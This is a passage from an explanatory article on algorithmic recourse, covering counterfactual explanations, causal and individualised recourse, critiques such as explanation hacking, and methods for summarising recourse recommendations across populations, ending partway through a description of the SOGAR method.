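# Algorithmic recourse beyond the individual: recommendations for whole populations and recourse sought on behalf of others

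## What is algorithmic recourse, and how can it go beyond the individual?

Algorithmic recourse is the ability to get an unfavourable automated decision reversed. Organisations increasingly use statistical models to make decisions about things such as loans, job interviews, insurance and public services, and people who are rejected usually want to know what would change the decision. Research on recourse, which took shape in computer science between 2017 and 2020, tries to compute this. Most of it deals with one rejected person at a time, who receives a list of changes to make alone.

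### A decision as a rule

In this research, a decision-maker is the organisation that runs an automated decision system. It applies a rule, f, to a list of facts about a person, x. These facts are called features and include things like income or years in a job. The resulting decision, f(x), is either favourable or unfavourable, and an affected person is someone who receives an unfavourable one.

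A hypothetical lender approves applicants whose income plus twice their savings is at least $60,000. It rejects five people.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Score | Shortfall | Extra savings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 54 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 48 | 3 | 54 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 44 | 1 | 46 | 14 | 7 |
| E | 52 | 3 | 58 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that only savings can change. Every extra thousand adds two points, so each applicant must save an extra thousand for every two points they fall short. The five applicants must save an extra 19 thousand in total.

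Anyone can work out the remedy from a rule this simple. That is harder with models that learn their rule from data, even small ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and it still had 941 adjustable weights.

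### From explanation to action

Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining a decision without examining the model's weights. A counterfactual explanation states which input values would have produced the favourable decision. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. To find such an explanation, a computer holds the model fixed and searches for the profile closest to the person's own that gets the desired output. Wachter and colleagues calculated the distance between profiles by dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how widely that feature varies in the data, then adding up the results. Minimising this distance tends to favour changing few features.

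They had three uses in mind: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to do better next time. Their law school data show why the last use needs something more. The network placed one black student below average. According to the explanation, it would have predicted an average result if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the entrance exam and had been white. This is good evidence that the network's output depends on race, but no student can act on it.

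Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the missing restriction into the search. An action, in their sense, is a change to one or more of a person's features, and they looked for the cheapest one that the person can actually take:

> minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = favourable and a ∈ A(x)

The symbols mean the following.

- x is the person's present features. For applicant A it is (50, 2).
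- a is the action, written as the amount to add to each feature. Saving 3 thousand more is (0, 3).
- x + a is the person's profile afterwards, here (50, 5), and f(x + a) is the decision the rule gives for it.
- A(x) is the set of actions open to someone whose features are x. (It has nothing to do with applicant A.)
- cost(a; x) is the recourse cost, a number standing for the effort that the action demands of this person.

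If income can rise as well, applicant A can either earn 6 thousand more or save 3 thousand more. Saving still takes less effort, as long as adding a thousand in savings takes less than twice the effort of adding a thousand in income.

Whether a person has recourse depends heavily on A(x), the set of actions available to them. The set must exclude changes a person can't make, such as altering their age or losing a doctorate. When no action in the set succeeds, the method of Ustun and colleagues proves that the model offers this person no recourse. They trained several models on credit data for 30,000 people and found that some of the models left people without recourse because of a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could give these people recourse by replacing that feature with one recording a recent default.

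The cost function is the least reliable part of the formula, because nobody observes effort directly. Ustun and colleagues measured it by rank in the population, so that a cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. In the credit data, a routine tuning choice with little effect on accuracy nearly doubled the median cost, from 0.20 to 0.39. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that still use this measure. By default, it treats a one-percentile change as equally hard for every feature and every person. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) objected in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that one student finds it easier to raise a test score and another to raise a grade average, and that the algorithm usually cannot distinguish between them.

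Writing x + a is a further simplification because it assumes that changing one feature leaves all the others unchanged. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) pointed out that features influence one another. For instance, a person cannot simply set a new credit score, but the score may change once the person pays debts regularly. They therefore replaced x + a with the profile that would result once the action had affected all the features, which requires a causal model of how the features are connected. They considered this the problem worth solving, but conceded that researchers often settle for the simpler one because the causal version needs stronger assumptions.

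### Counting successes

Cost alone is not enough to evaluate a method that issues recommendations to many people. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, defined effectiveness as the share of affected people whose decision flips if they carry out the recommended action. Coverage is the share who receive any recommendation. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, counted the people whom a set of recommendations reaches separately from those for whom acting on it does not change the decision.

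Suppose the lender writes only to A, B and D and advises each to save 3 thousand more. Coverage is three out of five. A and B reach 60 but D reaches only 52, so effectiveness is two out of five. Chatzis and colleagues instead count the failures, which they call recourse loss. Their method gives everyone a recommendation, so the shares it helps and fails add up to the whole affected population.

Papers use "coverage" in different ways, so a reader comparing them has to check which meaning applies. Kavouras and colleagues note that the word is also used to mean effectiveness. In the survey by Karimi and colleagues, it means the number of people for whom the search algorithm finds an answer when one exists. A claim of high coverage could therefore mean three different things, and only one of them implies that the advice works for most affected people.

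### Three definitions of recourse

Before the term "recourse" was used, data-mining researchers had studied the search behind the formula as "inverse classification", and a related line of work looked for changes that would raise a business's profits. Ustun and colleagues focused the search on the person affected by the decision. Others quickly adopted their term but gave it different meanings, three of which the survey compares.

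Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues define recourse as "an actionable set of changes" that a person can make to improve the outcome (*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, 2019). Ustun and colleagues define it as "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed ...". Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define it as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies", and add that the process must work in a range of possible situations, not only the one that occurred.

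The first definition treats recourse as a list of changes, but those changes may not be realistic. Joshi and colleagues wanted lists that lead to realistic profiles, so they searched only among combinations of features that are reasonably common in the population. For one client in a set of credit card data, the earlier method of Ustun and colleagues had proposed raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010. The new method spread the change over several features, but one of its suggestions put the highest bill of the past six months below the most recent bill, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledged.

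Under the second definition, a person either has or lacks recourse with respect to a particular model, so an auditor can test for it before anyone deploys the model. The definition's weakness is that it assumes a fixed model. Decision-makers update their models, and a student who spends a year raising a grade average to meet a university's cutoff may find that the cutoff has gone up. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano proposed that a recommendation should stay valid, permanently or until a stated date, even if the rule has changed for everyone else.

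Their own definition is the broadest of the three. They are concerned with planning. Someone who needs a loan to buy a car, and the car to get to a job, can plan sensibly only if they can expect to put right a refusal along the way. Recourse in this sense is an ongoing condition of a person's life, and each reversed decision is one use of it. The definition also doesn't specify who gets the decision reversed, whereas the other two identify the affected person as the one who acts.

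The narrower view of recourse persists. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) assembles 27 recourse methods in one testing framework and sorts them into six families by how they search, but it still describes their purpose as advising an individual on which features to modify.

### Recourse and appeal

The remedy for an unfavourable decision depends on whether the facts behind it are correct. If a person really has defaulted on several loans, they must improve their finances before a lender that applies its rule correctly will approve them. If their file shows a default that never happened, someone needs to correct the file. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call the first remedy recourse narrowly conceived and the second one appeal. Both are recourse in the broad sense. In their view, a person who faces many errors with no prospect of appeal is at least as badly off as one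 who faces accurate decisions with no understandable way to reverse them.

The formula gives the same answer whether the applicant's circumstances need to change or the lender's data is wrong. Suppose applicant A needs savings of 5 thousand and the lender's file shows 2 thousand. If the file is right, A must save another 3 thousand. If the lender has overlooked an account holding 3 thousand, A should already have been given the loan and need only send a bank statement. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore suggested that a notice of refusal should cover both cases. Their model wording describes the profile that would have succeeded, names an authority to contact if the person believes that profile already describes them, and otherwise gives a date by which to make the changes.

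Wachter and colleagues had similarly distinguished contesting a decision from altering future ones. They noted that challenging an unwelcome decision will often fail if the decision is accurate. Their grounds for a challenge included wrong data, dubious inferences and other flaws in the system's reasoning, and appeal is best understood as covering all of these. They also thought counterfactual explanations could help people appeal. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, and an explanation that picks out the few that mattered shows the person where to look for mistakes.

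A method built only for recourse in the narrow sense can miss those mistakes. A(x) rightly excludes changing a past default, because nobody can undo one, but a search confined to A(x) will also never suggest correcting a false record of a default, which is easy to do.

### Beyond the individual

The formula describes one person, who is also expected to act. Karimi and colleagues considered what happens when either assumption is dropped, in a short passage of their survey headed "Beyond individualized recourse".

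Someone other than the affected person may exercise recourse. For example, a relative may choose a treatment for an incapacitated patient, or a lawyer may seek a remedy for a client. The costs and the set of feasible actions then have to reflect the limits on both people. If D's sister offers to put the missing 7 thousand into D's account, the relevant cost is how hard it is for her to find the money. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano had already observed that the formula does not specify whether A(x) contains only actions the affected person can take, and they recommended a formal role for fiduciaries, who are representatives bound to act in the represented person's interest.

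Recourse can also concern a group. Comparing the changes that different subpopulations must make to get a better decision from a model may show that the model treats some of them worse. Rawal and Lakkaraju designed their method for this purpose, summarising the recommendations for a whole population in a small set of rules. The survey also discusses collective action, in which campaigners may bring about a change in the law that no single person could achieve. Such a change can make recourse easier for every member of the group at once. Karimi and colleagues left modelling these cases to future work.

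Whether collective action of this kind counts as recourse depends on the definition. None of the five applicants can change the lender's threshold alone. If together they persuaded the lender to lower it from 60 to 54, A, B and E would qualify without saving anything, C would need to save 2 thousand more and D 4 thousand, and the total extra savings needed would fall from 19 thousand to 6 thousand. Ustun and colleagues' definition holds the model fixed, so lowering the threshold would not count as recourse. It could count under Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's definition if the applicants could rely on having such a route again.

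## Why is a counterfactual explanation for one person not enough?

Critics have raised several objections to giving a rejected person a single counterfactual explanation. Better advice to that person would answer some of them. Others concern the decision-maker's freedom to choose what to disclose, or differences between groups that no single explanation can show.

### A destination without a route

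A counterfactual explanation does not tell a person how to reach the profile it describes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrated this with a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. A search that treats the two features as independent finds two nearby profiles that would be approved. One has a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, and the other has the same salary and a balance of $30,000.

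Now suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A causal model expresses this as an equation:

> balance = 0.3 × salary + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects the balance. Working out what a raise would do takes three steps.

1. Find u from the applicant's present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say 85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance with the same u: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

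The score is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation. Karimi and colleagues measured the cost of each change by dividing it by the feature's range in the data. On that measure, the raise also has about half the cost of adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

Advice that ignores causal links can also fail. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team wants a better rice yield and can choose only where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might lead them to plant on higher ground. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, the colder air may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues proved that copying the changes from a counterfactual explanation generally produces the intended profile only if the changed features don't influence any others.

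They then compared the effort required of 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky borrowers. Actions copied from counterfactual explanations took 39% more effort on average than those from the causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years if he copied the counterfactual explanation. The causal method found that he could wait one year and ask for $800 less credit, because a smaller loan also shortens the repayment period. But Karimi and colleagues had estimated the causal equations themselves, so these figures depend on the equations being right.

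### When nobody knows the equations

In practice, nobody knows the true equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, without them, recourse generally cannot be guaranteed when an action affects other features, however much data the decision-maker collects. Their proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions for every observation and experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular person if one feature had been different. No data can show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change.

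They therefore replaced the guarantee with a probability, and tried two ways of calculating it. The individualised approach assumes that unobserved influences are added on, as u is above, and follow a bell curve. It then averages over many equations that fit the data.

Subpopulation-based recourse makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It holds the features that the action cannot affect at the person's own values, and averages the action's effect over people who share those values. For a raise, these might be people of the same age and education. The recommended action is the cheapest one that satisfies

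> average model output after the action ≥ 0.5 + safety margin

where 0.5 is the output at which the lender approves. The margin grows with the spread of the outputs. Both approaches still require someone to know which features influence which, and to assume that no hidden factor influences several of them.

The researchers tested the approaches on simulated loan applicants with seven features. They wrote the true equations behind the simulation, so they could check whether each recommendation worked. The table gives the results for one of three lending models, with cost as a percentage of each feature's range.

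| Basis for predicting an action's effect | Effectiveness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One estimate, linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One estimate, non-linear equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Individualised average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

Trusting a single estimate failed much less often with the other two lending models, working for 80% to 94% of applicants. Averaging over similar people required the largest changes from applicants here and was slightly less reliable than the individualised approach. In a smaller simulation where the unobserved influences were not simply additive, averaging worked for everyone, compared with 95% for the individualised approach.

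The choice also depends on whether the unobserved influences last. The individualised calculation is the natural one if they are lasting facts about the person, but an average over similar people may be more appropriate if they include circumstances that may change before the next application.

Despite its name, subpopulation-based recourse recommends an action to only one person. The method uses similar people only to calculate that recommendation. The action may also fail for that person, even if it would work for most of the others.

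### Features are not actions

A person can raise their income in several ways. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, considered a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. Suppose an applicant needs $5,000 more income. Taking a new job that pays $5,000 more resets their time in the job to zero, so the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise in their current job instead, both features improve, and a raise of less than $5,000 may be enough.

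"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" identifies four assumptions. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Another is that the data can show which changes are equally large. In one lender's data, a year in a job might count as much as $5,000 of income, and in a competitor's, as much as $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, for reasons unrelated to how hard either change is.

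Explanations also tend to treat the decision in isolation from the rest of the person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one just to build up time there. Leaving features out of the explanation adds to the problem, because an applicant who is told only about income and debt may change jobs without learning that the lender counts time in the job.

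The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, gives a yes-or-no answer and responds in the same direction whenever a feature rises. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who stays for five years loses the benefit. Lenders also set interest rates, and an explanation of how to get a loan at a high rate may not show how to get one at a low rate.

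Recommending actions instead of feature changes answers part of this critique. In *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, Naggita, Walter and Blum (2024) consider someone trying to reach a healthy waist-to-hip ratio. A feature-based explanation lists new daily amounts of calcium, copper, iron and other nutrients, while their method names foods to eat. The method starts from a list of actions, each with a cost and a known effect on every feature, and finds the combination with the lowest total cost that changes the decision. Because one action can change several features, the method can account for a new job that raises income and also resets time in the job.

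But someone has to compile the list and estimate the effects. When the effects are unknown, Naggita and colleagues propose learning from records of the best actions for earlier people. Neither version shows what an action would require of a particular person or how it would affect the rest of that person's life.

### What a particular person can change

The set A(x) is supposed to depend on the person, but designers often decide once, for everyone, which features people can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano objected that some Americans can't reduce their debt because the interest on their student loans is too high for them to ever pay the loans down, especially since US law rarely lets bankruptcy cancel such loans. An undocumented immigrant may also be unable to open a savings or retirement account.

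A person may also be unable to change several features together, even if they could change each one alone. For example, someone could leave work and borrow money to take a master's degree, or work overtime to pay off debt and postpone the degree. They may be unable to follow advice to get the degree, spend less and repay more each month.

Advice from different decision-makers can conflict in the same way. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who has failed to find a job. Research universities advise publishing more, while small liberal arts colleges advise against it and recommend building a stronger teaching record.

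Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, measured how much limits of this kind could matter. They simulated loan applicants and treated income, savings, loan amount and loan duration as changeable in general, but let each applicant change only a random selection of these. One method was given the true causal equations and searched each applicant's options. It accepted only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current one. A much faster neural network favoured plausible results but did not require them.

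| Features each applicant can change | Search: effectiveness | Network: effectiveness | Network: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The network's effectiveness is misleading. When applicants could change two features, it found a successful profile for almost all of them, but more than half of these profiles were less likely than the applicants' original profiles. The search method rejected such profiles and found no remedy for nearly half of the applicants. More accurate information about each person would not have helped these applicants, because they had no plausible option.

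In another case study, Budde and colleagues let each person change only two features, but varied which two. People with one profile could mostly change income and savings, while people with the other could mostly change loan amount and duration. When 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants had the first profile, the cost and plausibility of recommendations differed by race, even though race affected no other feature and had no bearing on the lending decision. Women already received costlier and less plausible recommendations than men, and non-white women fared worst. Assuming that everyone could change all four features would have hidden the racial gap.

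Budde and colleagues lacked representative data on what people can really change, so they invented the limits in both experiments. Their results show that such limits can leave many people without recourse and hide unfairness, but they don't show how often this happens to real applicants.

### Choosing among many explanations

One decision usually has many counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues thought that a varied selection would often be more informative than the closest one alone, but the decision-maker usually makes that selection.

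Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that rejects a 65-year-old's loan application mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully say either that the applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or that they would have received it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The second explanation gives the applicant something to do, but it hides the main reason for the refusal, which might be grounds for a legal challenge, and makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility.

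"Explanation hacking" means searching through the possible explanations for a decision to find ones that serve the searcher's interests. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers make choices about their data and analysis until they get a statistically significant result. A complex model may offer thousands of explanations for one decision, so a company can look for those that hide bias, or give different people conflicting explanations. Barocas and colleagues described how a lender could similarly tell applicants how to qualify for the interest rate that earns the lender the most.

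A decision-maker can unintentionally conceal the main reason for a decision. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) pointed out in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse methods discard explanations involving unchangeable features, which can hide a model's reliance on those features. They therefore proposed treating recourse as recommendation, separate from explanation.

The argument about hacking rests on opportunity and incentive, and its example uses a hypothetical bank. Still, the incentive is real enough that outside rules should govern the choice of explanation. Requiring companies to give many explanations would reduce their discretion, but Barocas and colleagues warned that enough explanations would eventually reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret.

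US credit law instead requires lenders to state all the principal reasons for a refusal. These notices can be vague, though. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

A notice can include both the main reason for a decision and a recommendation, so there is little need to choose between them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations that help people understand a decision are ethically preferable to those that offer recourse, but a 65-year-old who learns that age was decisive may still want to know whether paying off debt would help.

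### What single explanations cannot show

A woman who is told to reduce her debt by $5,000 can't tell whether a man in her position would have had to reduce his by only $2,000. Rawal and Lakkaraju designed their population-wide summaries to show decision-makers such differences before they deploy a model.

In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill (2025) trained a model on simulated mortgage data to be accurate and to equalise the average recourse cost for men and women. The model refused 90% of the women and 70% of the men who should have been approved. Among those it wrongly refused, coverage (the share of people with an available action that would succeed) was 24% lower for women. It also approved 18% of the men who should have been refused, but none of the women. Neither an individual recommendation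 nor a comparison of average costs would have revealed these differences.

This argument supports looking at many recommendations together, but it does not show that people should be given the same one. An auditor can compute an individual recommendation for everyone in a dataset and then compare the groups, as Boxer and Neill did. Whether a short summary is better for auditing bias than a large set of individual results is a separate, empirical question.

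### Why individual advice is still needed

Advice based on averages also fails some people. Suppose the hypothetical lender from the previous section tells all five applicants to save an extra 3.8 thousand, the average of what they need. A, B and E would qualify, though E would save almost four times as much as necessary. C and D, who started furthest from the threshold, would save the money and be refused again. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano objected to recommending the average or most common route because it favours the majority at the expense of minorities and outliers. They were particularly concerned about people who are already badly off.

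Asking people what they can change can help personalise recommendations. Budde and colleagues suggest that applicants first mark the features they cannot change, and then perhaps rank the others by difficulty. In their loan simulation, the neural network recommended changing a person's least preferred feature in 85% of cases without rankings and in under 5% with them. Effectiveness barely changed, but the share of plausible results fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%. Rankings cannot replace marking the unchangeable features, since a feature at the bottom of someone's list may be one they cannot change at all.

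Tailoring advice without asking is more intrusive, because a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans for further study. Barocas and colleagues compared this with hiring a lawyer, to whom people willingly give private information and hand over some decisions. Unlike a lawyer, though, a lender has no duty to act in the interest of the person it advises. More tailoring also gives a company more explanations to choose from, so it may worsen explanation hacking even as it makes the advice more feasible. Where a decision-maker cannot personalise, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend offering several options and letting the person choose.

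### Three further assumptions

Even a perfectly personalised recommendation leaves three assumptions of the formula in place.

- **The affected person acts alone.** The search usually leaves out help from anyone else.
- **Nobody else acts.** The formula calculates the decision for one changed profile while everyone else's stays the same. If applicants compete for a limited number of loans, many of them may follow the advice they receive and some will still be refused.
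- **The rule stays fixed.** Lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession or a change in how borrowers behave.

Barocas and colleagues noted that lenders' explanations could cause such a change in behaviour if many borrowers acted on them. This could lead a lender to replace the rule on which the explanations were based.

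## How is a short set of recommendations computed for a whole population?

A recourse summary divides the affected people into a few subgroups and recommends one action to each. Using fewer subgroups makes the summary easier to read, but people often have to do more under a shared recommendation than under an individual one. Methods differ mainly in how they form the subgroups and how they weigh this extra effort against the number of people for whom the recommended action doesn't work.

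### The price of sharing an action

The hypothetical lender's five rejected applicants, A to E, need to save an extra 3, 3, 5, 7 and 1 thousand. If the same advice has to work for all of them, everyone must save 7 thousand more, because D is furthest from the threshold and needs that much. Dividing the applicants by income and advising each group separately reduces the total they must save.

| Groups | Advice | Total extra savings |
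|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone saves 7 | 35 |
| 2 | A, B and E (income of 48 or more) save 3; C and D save 7 | 23 |
| 3 | As above, but C saves 5 | 21 |
| 4 | As above, but E saves 1 | 19 |

Four groups are enough to match the cost of individual advice, because A and B need the same amount.

This pattern holds in general. According to Chatzis and colleagues, *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single action for everyone can become arbitrarily expensive when some people are far from approval, and that adding subgroups can only improve the best achievable result. A summary can also cost less if it leaves some people unapproved. Telling all five applicants to save 3 thousand would cost them 15 thousand in total, but the lender would refuse C and D again.

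Kavouras and colleagues showed that computing individual advice for everyone and keeping the few most useful actions can miss an action that works for several people. Suppose a lender sets one minimum for income and another for savings, and one applicant falls short only on income and another only on savings. The first applicant's easiest action is to earn more, and the second's is to save more. The only single action that works for both is to earn more and save more. A search limited to each person's easiest action would never consider it, because it is the easiest action for neither of them.

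Kavouras and colleagues proved that choosing the best few actions is NP-hard, even from a fixed list, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Most methods are therefore designed to find a good set of recommendations without proving that it is the best.

Kavouras and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of output. An explicit summary states who should take which action. An implicit summary only lists actions, and each person takes the easiest one that works for them. With the list "save 3 or save 7", the applicants would again save 23 thousand in total, and nobody would need to divide them by income. But each applicant would need a way to find out which action works for them.

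### Building rules from common conditions

AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), the method of Rawal and Lakkaraju, produces an explicit summary made of if-then rules on two levels. The outer condition describes a subgroup. The inner rule gives the present values of some features and the values they should change to. A summary for the hypothetical lender could read:

- If income is at least 48: if savings are below 5, then raise savings to 6.
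- If income is below 48: if savings are at most 5, then raise savings to 10.

These rules set a target to reach instead of a fixed amount to change by, so people under the same rule may have to make different changes. Here A would save another 4 thousand, B and E 3 thousand each, C 5 thousand and D 9 thousand, or 24 thousand in total.

AReS can work with any model, since it needs only the model's decisions. It builds the summary in three steps.

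1. It divides numerical features into ranges and finds conditions that often occur together in the data. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, a combination had to hold for at least 1% of the people.
2. It combines these conditions into triples, each with a subgroup, a set of present values and a set of new values. The present and new values must concern the same features, and at least one must differ.
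3. It selects a small set of triples with a high score.

The score has four parts:

> maximise λ₁(U₁ − failures) + λ₂(people covered) + λ₃(U₃ − feature costs) + λ₄(U₄ − size of changes)

Each U is the largest value that the quantity after it can take, so no part is negative. The λs are weights that a user or a tuning procedure can set. Feature costs reflect how hard each feature is to change, while the size of a change is the number of ranges a person must move through. The selection must also stay within limits on the number of rules, conditions per rule and subgroups. Rawal and Lakkaraju set these at 20, 7 and 10.

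Both cost terms are sums over rules, not over people, so a rule that recommends raising income counts the same whether it applies to a thousand people or ten. The score favors low-cost rules, but it doesn't measure the total effort the population would need to follow a summary.

The feature costs can come from experts. Rawal and Lakkaraju reasoned that experts would struggle to put a number on the difficulty of changing a feature, but could say which of two features is harder to change. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning such comparisons into scores, assumes that

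> share of comparisons in which feature i is harder than feature j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two costs. If income is harder than savings in 80% of comparisons, then e^βᵢ is four times e^βⱼ, and income costs about 1.4 more (the natural logarithm of 4). The comparisons determine only differences between costs, so the zero point has to come from an additional assumption. The costs are also the same for everyone and don't depend on one another, as Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, objected. Rawal and Lakkaraju did not consult experts in their own experiments. They drew the comparison results at random, and one of the conference reviewers of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper called the lack of a proper test a critical gap.

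To select the triples, AReS uses local search, which makes small changes to a candidate set to raise its score. The score has a property called submodularity: adding a rule to a large set helps no more than adding it to a smaller set within it, because the larger set may already cover the same people. This property gives the search a guarantee. With k constraints, its score is at least

> 1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

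of the best possible score, where δ is a small positive number. For the three limits above, that is just under 19%. Rawal and Lakkaraju derived a limit on failures from this guarantee, for models that offer everyone some recourse. With three constraints, the limit is about 81% of affected people. The guarantee is therefore far too weak to show that a summary is any good, and only experiments can do that.

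AReS also lacks consistency, because a person may match several rules or none. When several apply, AReS uses the one most likely to succeed, but anyone who matches none gets no recommendation. Forming the triples is also slow. A thousand candidate conditions give a billion possible combinations of three, though most are not valid triples.

The best argument for giving the rules two levels is that an auditor can reserve the outer level for the features they want to compare, even though a longer condition on a single level could describe the same subgroup. For example, a loan manager can restrict the outer level to whether applicants are foreign workers and see the recommendations for each group side by side.

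### Merging similar people

Kavouras and colleagues start from people instead of conditions. C-GLANCE, the first of their two algorithms, produces an implicit summary and lets the user choose how many actions it contains.

1. Divide the affected people into many small clusters with similar features.
2. Take the average profile of each cluster and use an individual recourse method to find several different actions that would get it approved.
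3. Merge the two closest clusters and pool their actions. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their average profiles plus the distance between their average actions.
4. Repeat step 3 until the chosen number of clusters remains.
5. From each cluster's pool, pick the action that works for the most members.

Suppose the user wants two actions, and each of the five applicants starts as a separate cluster whose only action is saving the amount that applicant needs. If all distances are in thousands, A and B merge first, then E joins them, and then C and D merge. The first cluster's pool contains "save 3" and "save 1", and the second's contains "save 5" and "save 7". Picking the most effective action from each gives "save 3" and "save 7", so the method finds the 23 thousand solution.

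Starting with small clusters lets the pool include actions found for people who need a larger change than the average profile does. If the algorithm had started with A, B and E in one cluster, their average profile would have had an income of 50 and savings of 2.67 thousand. This profile needs another 2.33 thousand in savings, but saving that amount works only for E.

The distance includes actions because two people with quite different profiles may need nearly the same change, and comparing only their profiles would separate them.

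In its last step, C-GLANCE puts the number of people an action works for ahead of the action's cost, so it would pick a high-cost action that works for 100 people over a low-cost one that works for 99. The clusters may also have no simple description, so a user can see the recommended actions but not what the people in each cluster have in common.

### Assigning actions with a decision tree

A decision tree describes who gets which recommendation. It sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether their income is at least 48 thousand, until each person reaches an end point, called a leaf. If every leaf has one action, everyone gets exactly one recommendation, along with the reason for it. The two-group solution for the five applicants is a tree with one question and two leaves.

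Kanamori and colleagues introduced trees of this kind and called them counterfactual explanation trees. One part of their method finds a single effective action for a given set of people, and the other decides how to divide people into sets. According to Chatzis and colleagues, the method looks for good questions by stochastic local search, which makes random changes to the tree and uses the results to guide the search. Each tree's score is its cost plus γ times its failures, where γ is a chosen weight. *CET*, the documentation for a later implementation of the method, gives defaults of 1,000 search steps and at most three levels of questions. The search can miss the best tree, and a user who dislikes the result has to choose another γ and start again.

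T-GLANCE, the second algorithm of Kavouras and colleagues, builds the tree from the top down. It starts with all affected people in one group, tries each possible question, and finds the most effective action it can for each resulting subgroup. It then keeps the question that most improves effectiveness and moves on to the next group. The user can limit the questions to certain features, which helps an auditor compare men with women or a public authority plan different measures for different regions. But choosing one question at a time can miss a better tree, because a question that barely improves effectiveness by itself may improve it a lot when combined with a later one.

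*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) introduces T-CREx, which trains trees to imitate the model and reads off regions where the favourable decision is likely. Each region is a set of ranges, such as an income of at least 48 and savings of at least 6. Rules called metarules then give the best target region for people with particular present features. The same computation can therefore serve both an individual and an auditor. However, because the trees only imitate the model, a region may include profiles that the model would refuse. Chatzis and colleagues also criticise T-CREx for putting short rules ahead of effectiveness and for not restricting which features people can change.

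### Computing every trade-off

SOGAR (Summaries of Optimal and Global Actionable Recourse), a method by Chatzis and colleagues, also assigns actions with a tree, but it finds the tree by exact search instead of searching randomly or choosing one question at a time. It has four steps.

1. List the possible actions. Each one flips a yes-or-no feature, switches a category, moves a number up or down by some ranges, or combines up to three such changes. The user can exclude features that people cannot change.
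2. Apply every action to every affected person, and store its cost and whether it fails. For 20,000 people and 1,000 actions, this means 20 million pairs of numbers.
3. Turn the features into yes-or-no questions.
4. Search all the trees within set limits on depth and number of leaves.

The last step uses dynamic programming, which solves small problems once and reuses the answers. This works because a tree's total cost is the sum of the costs in its two branches, and its failures add up the same way. The best options for one group of people therefore don't depend on what the tree recommends to anyone else.

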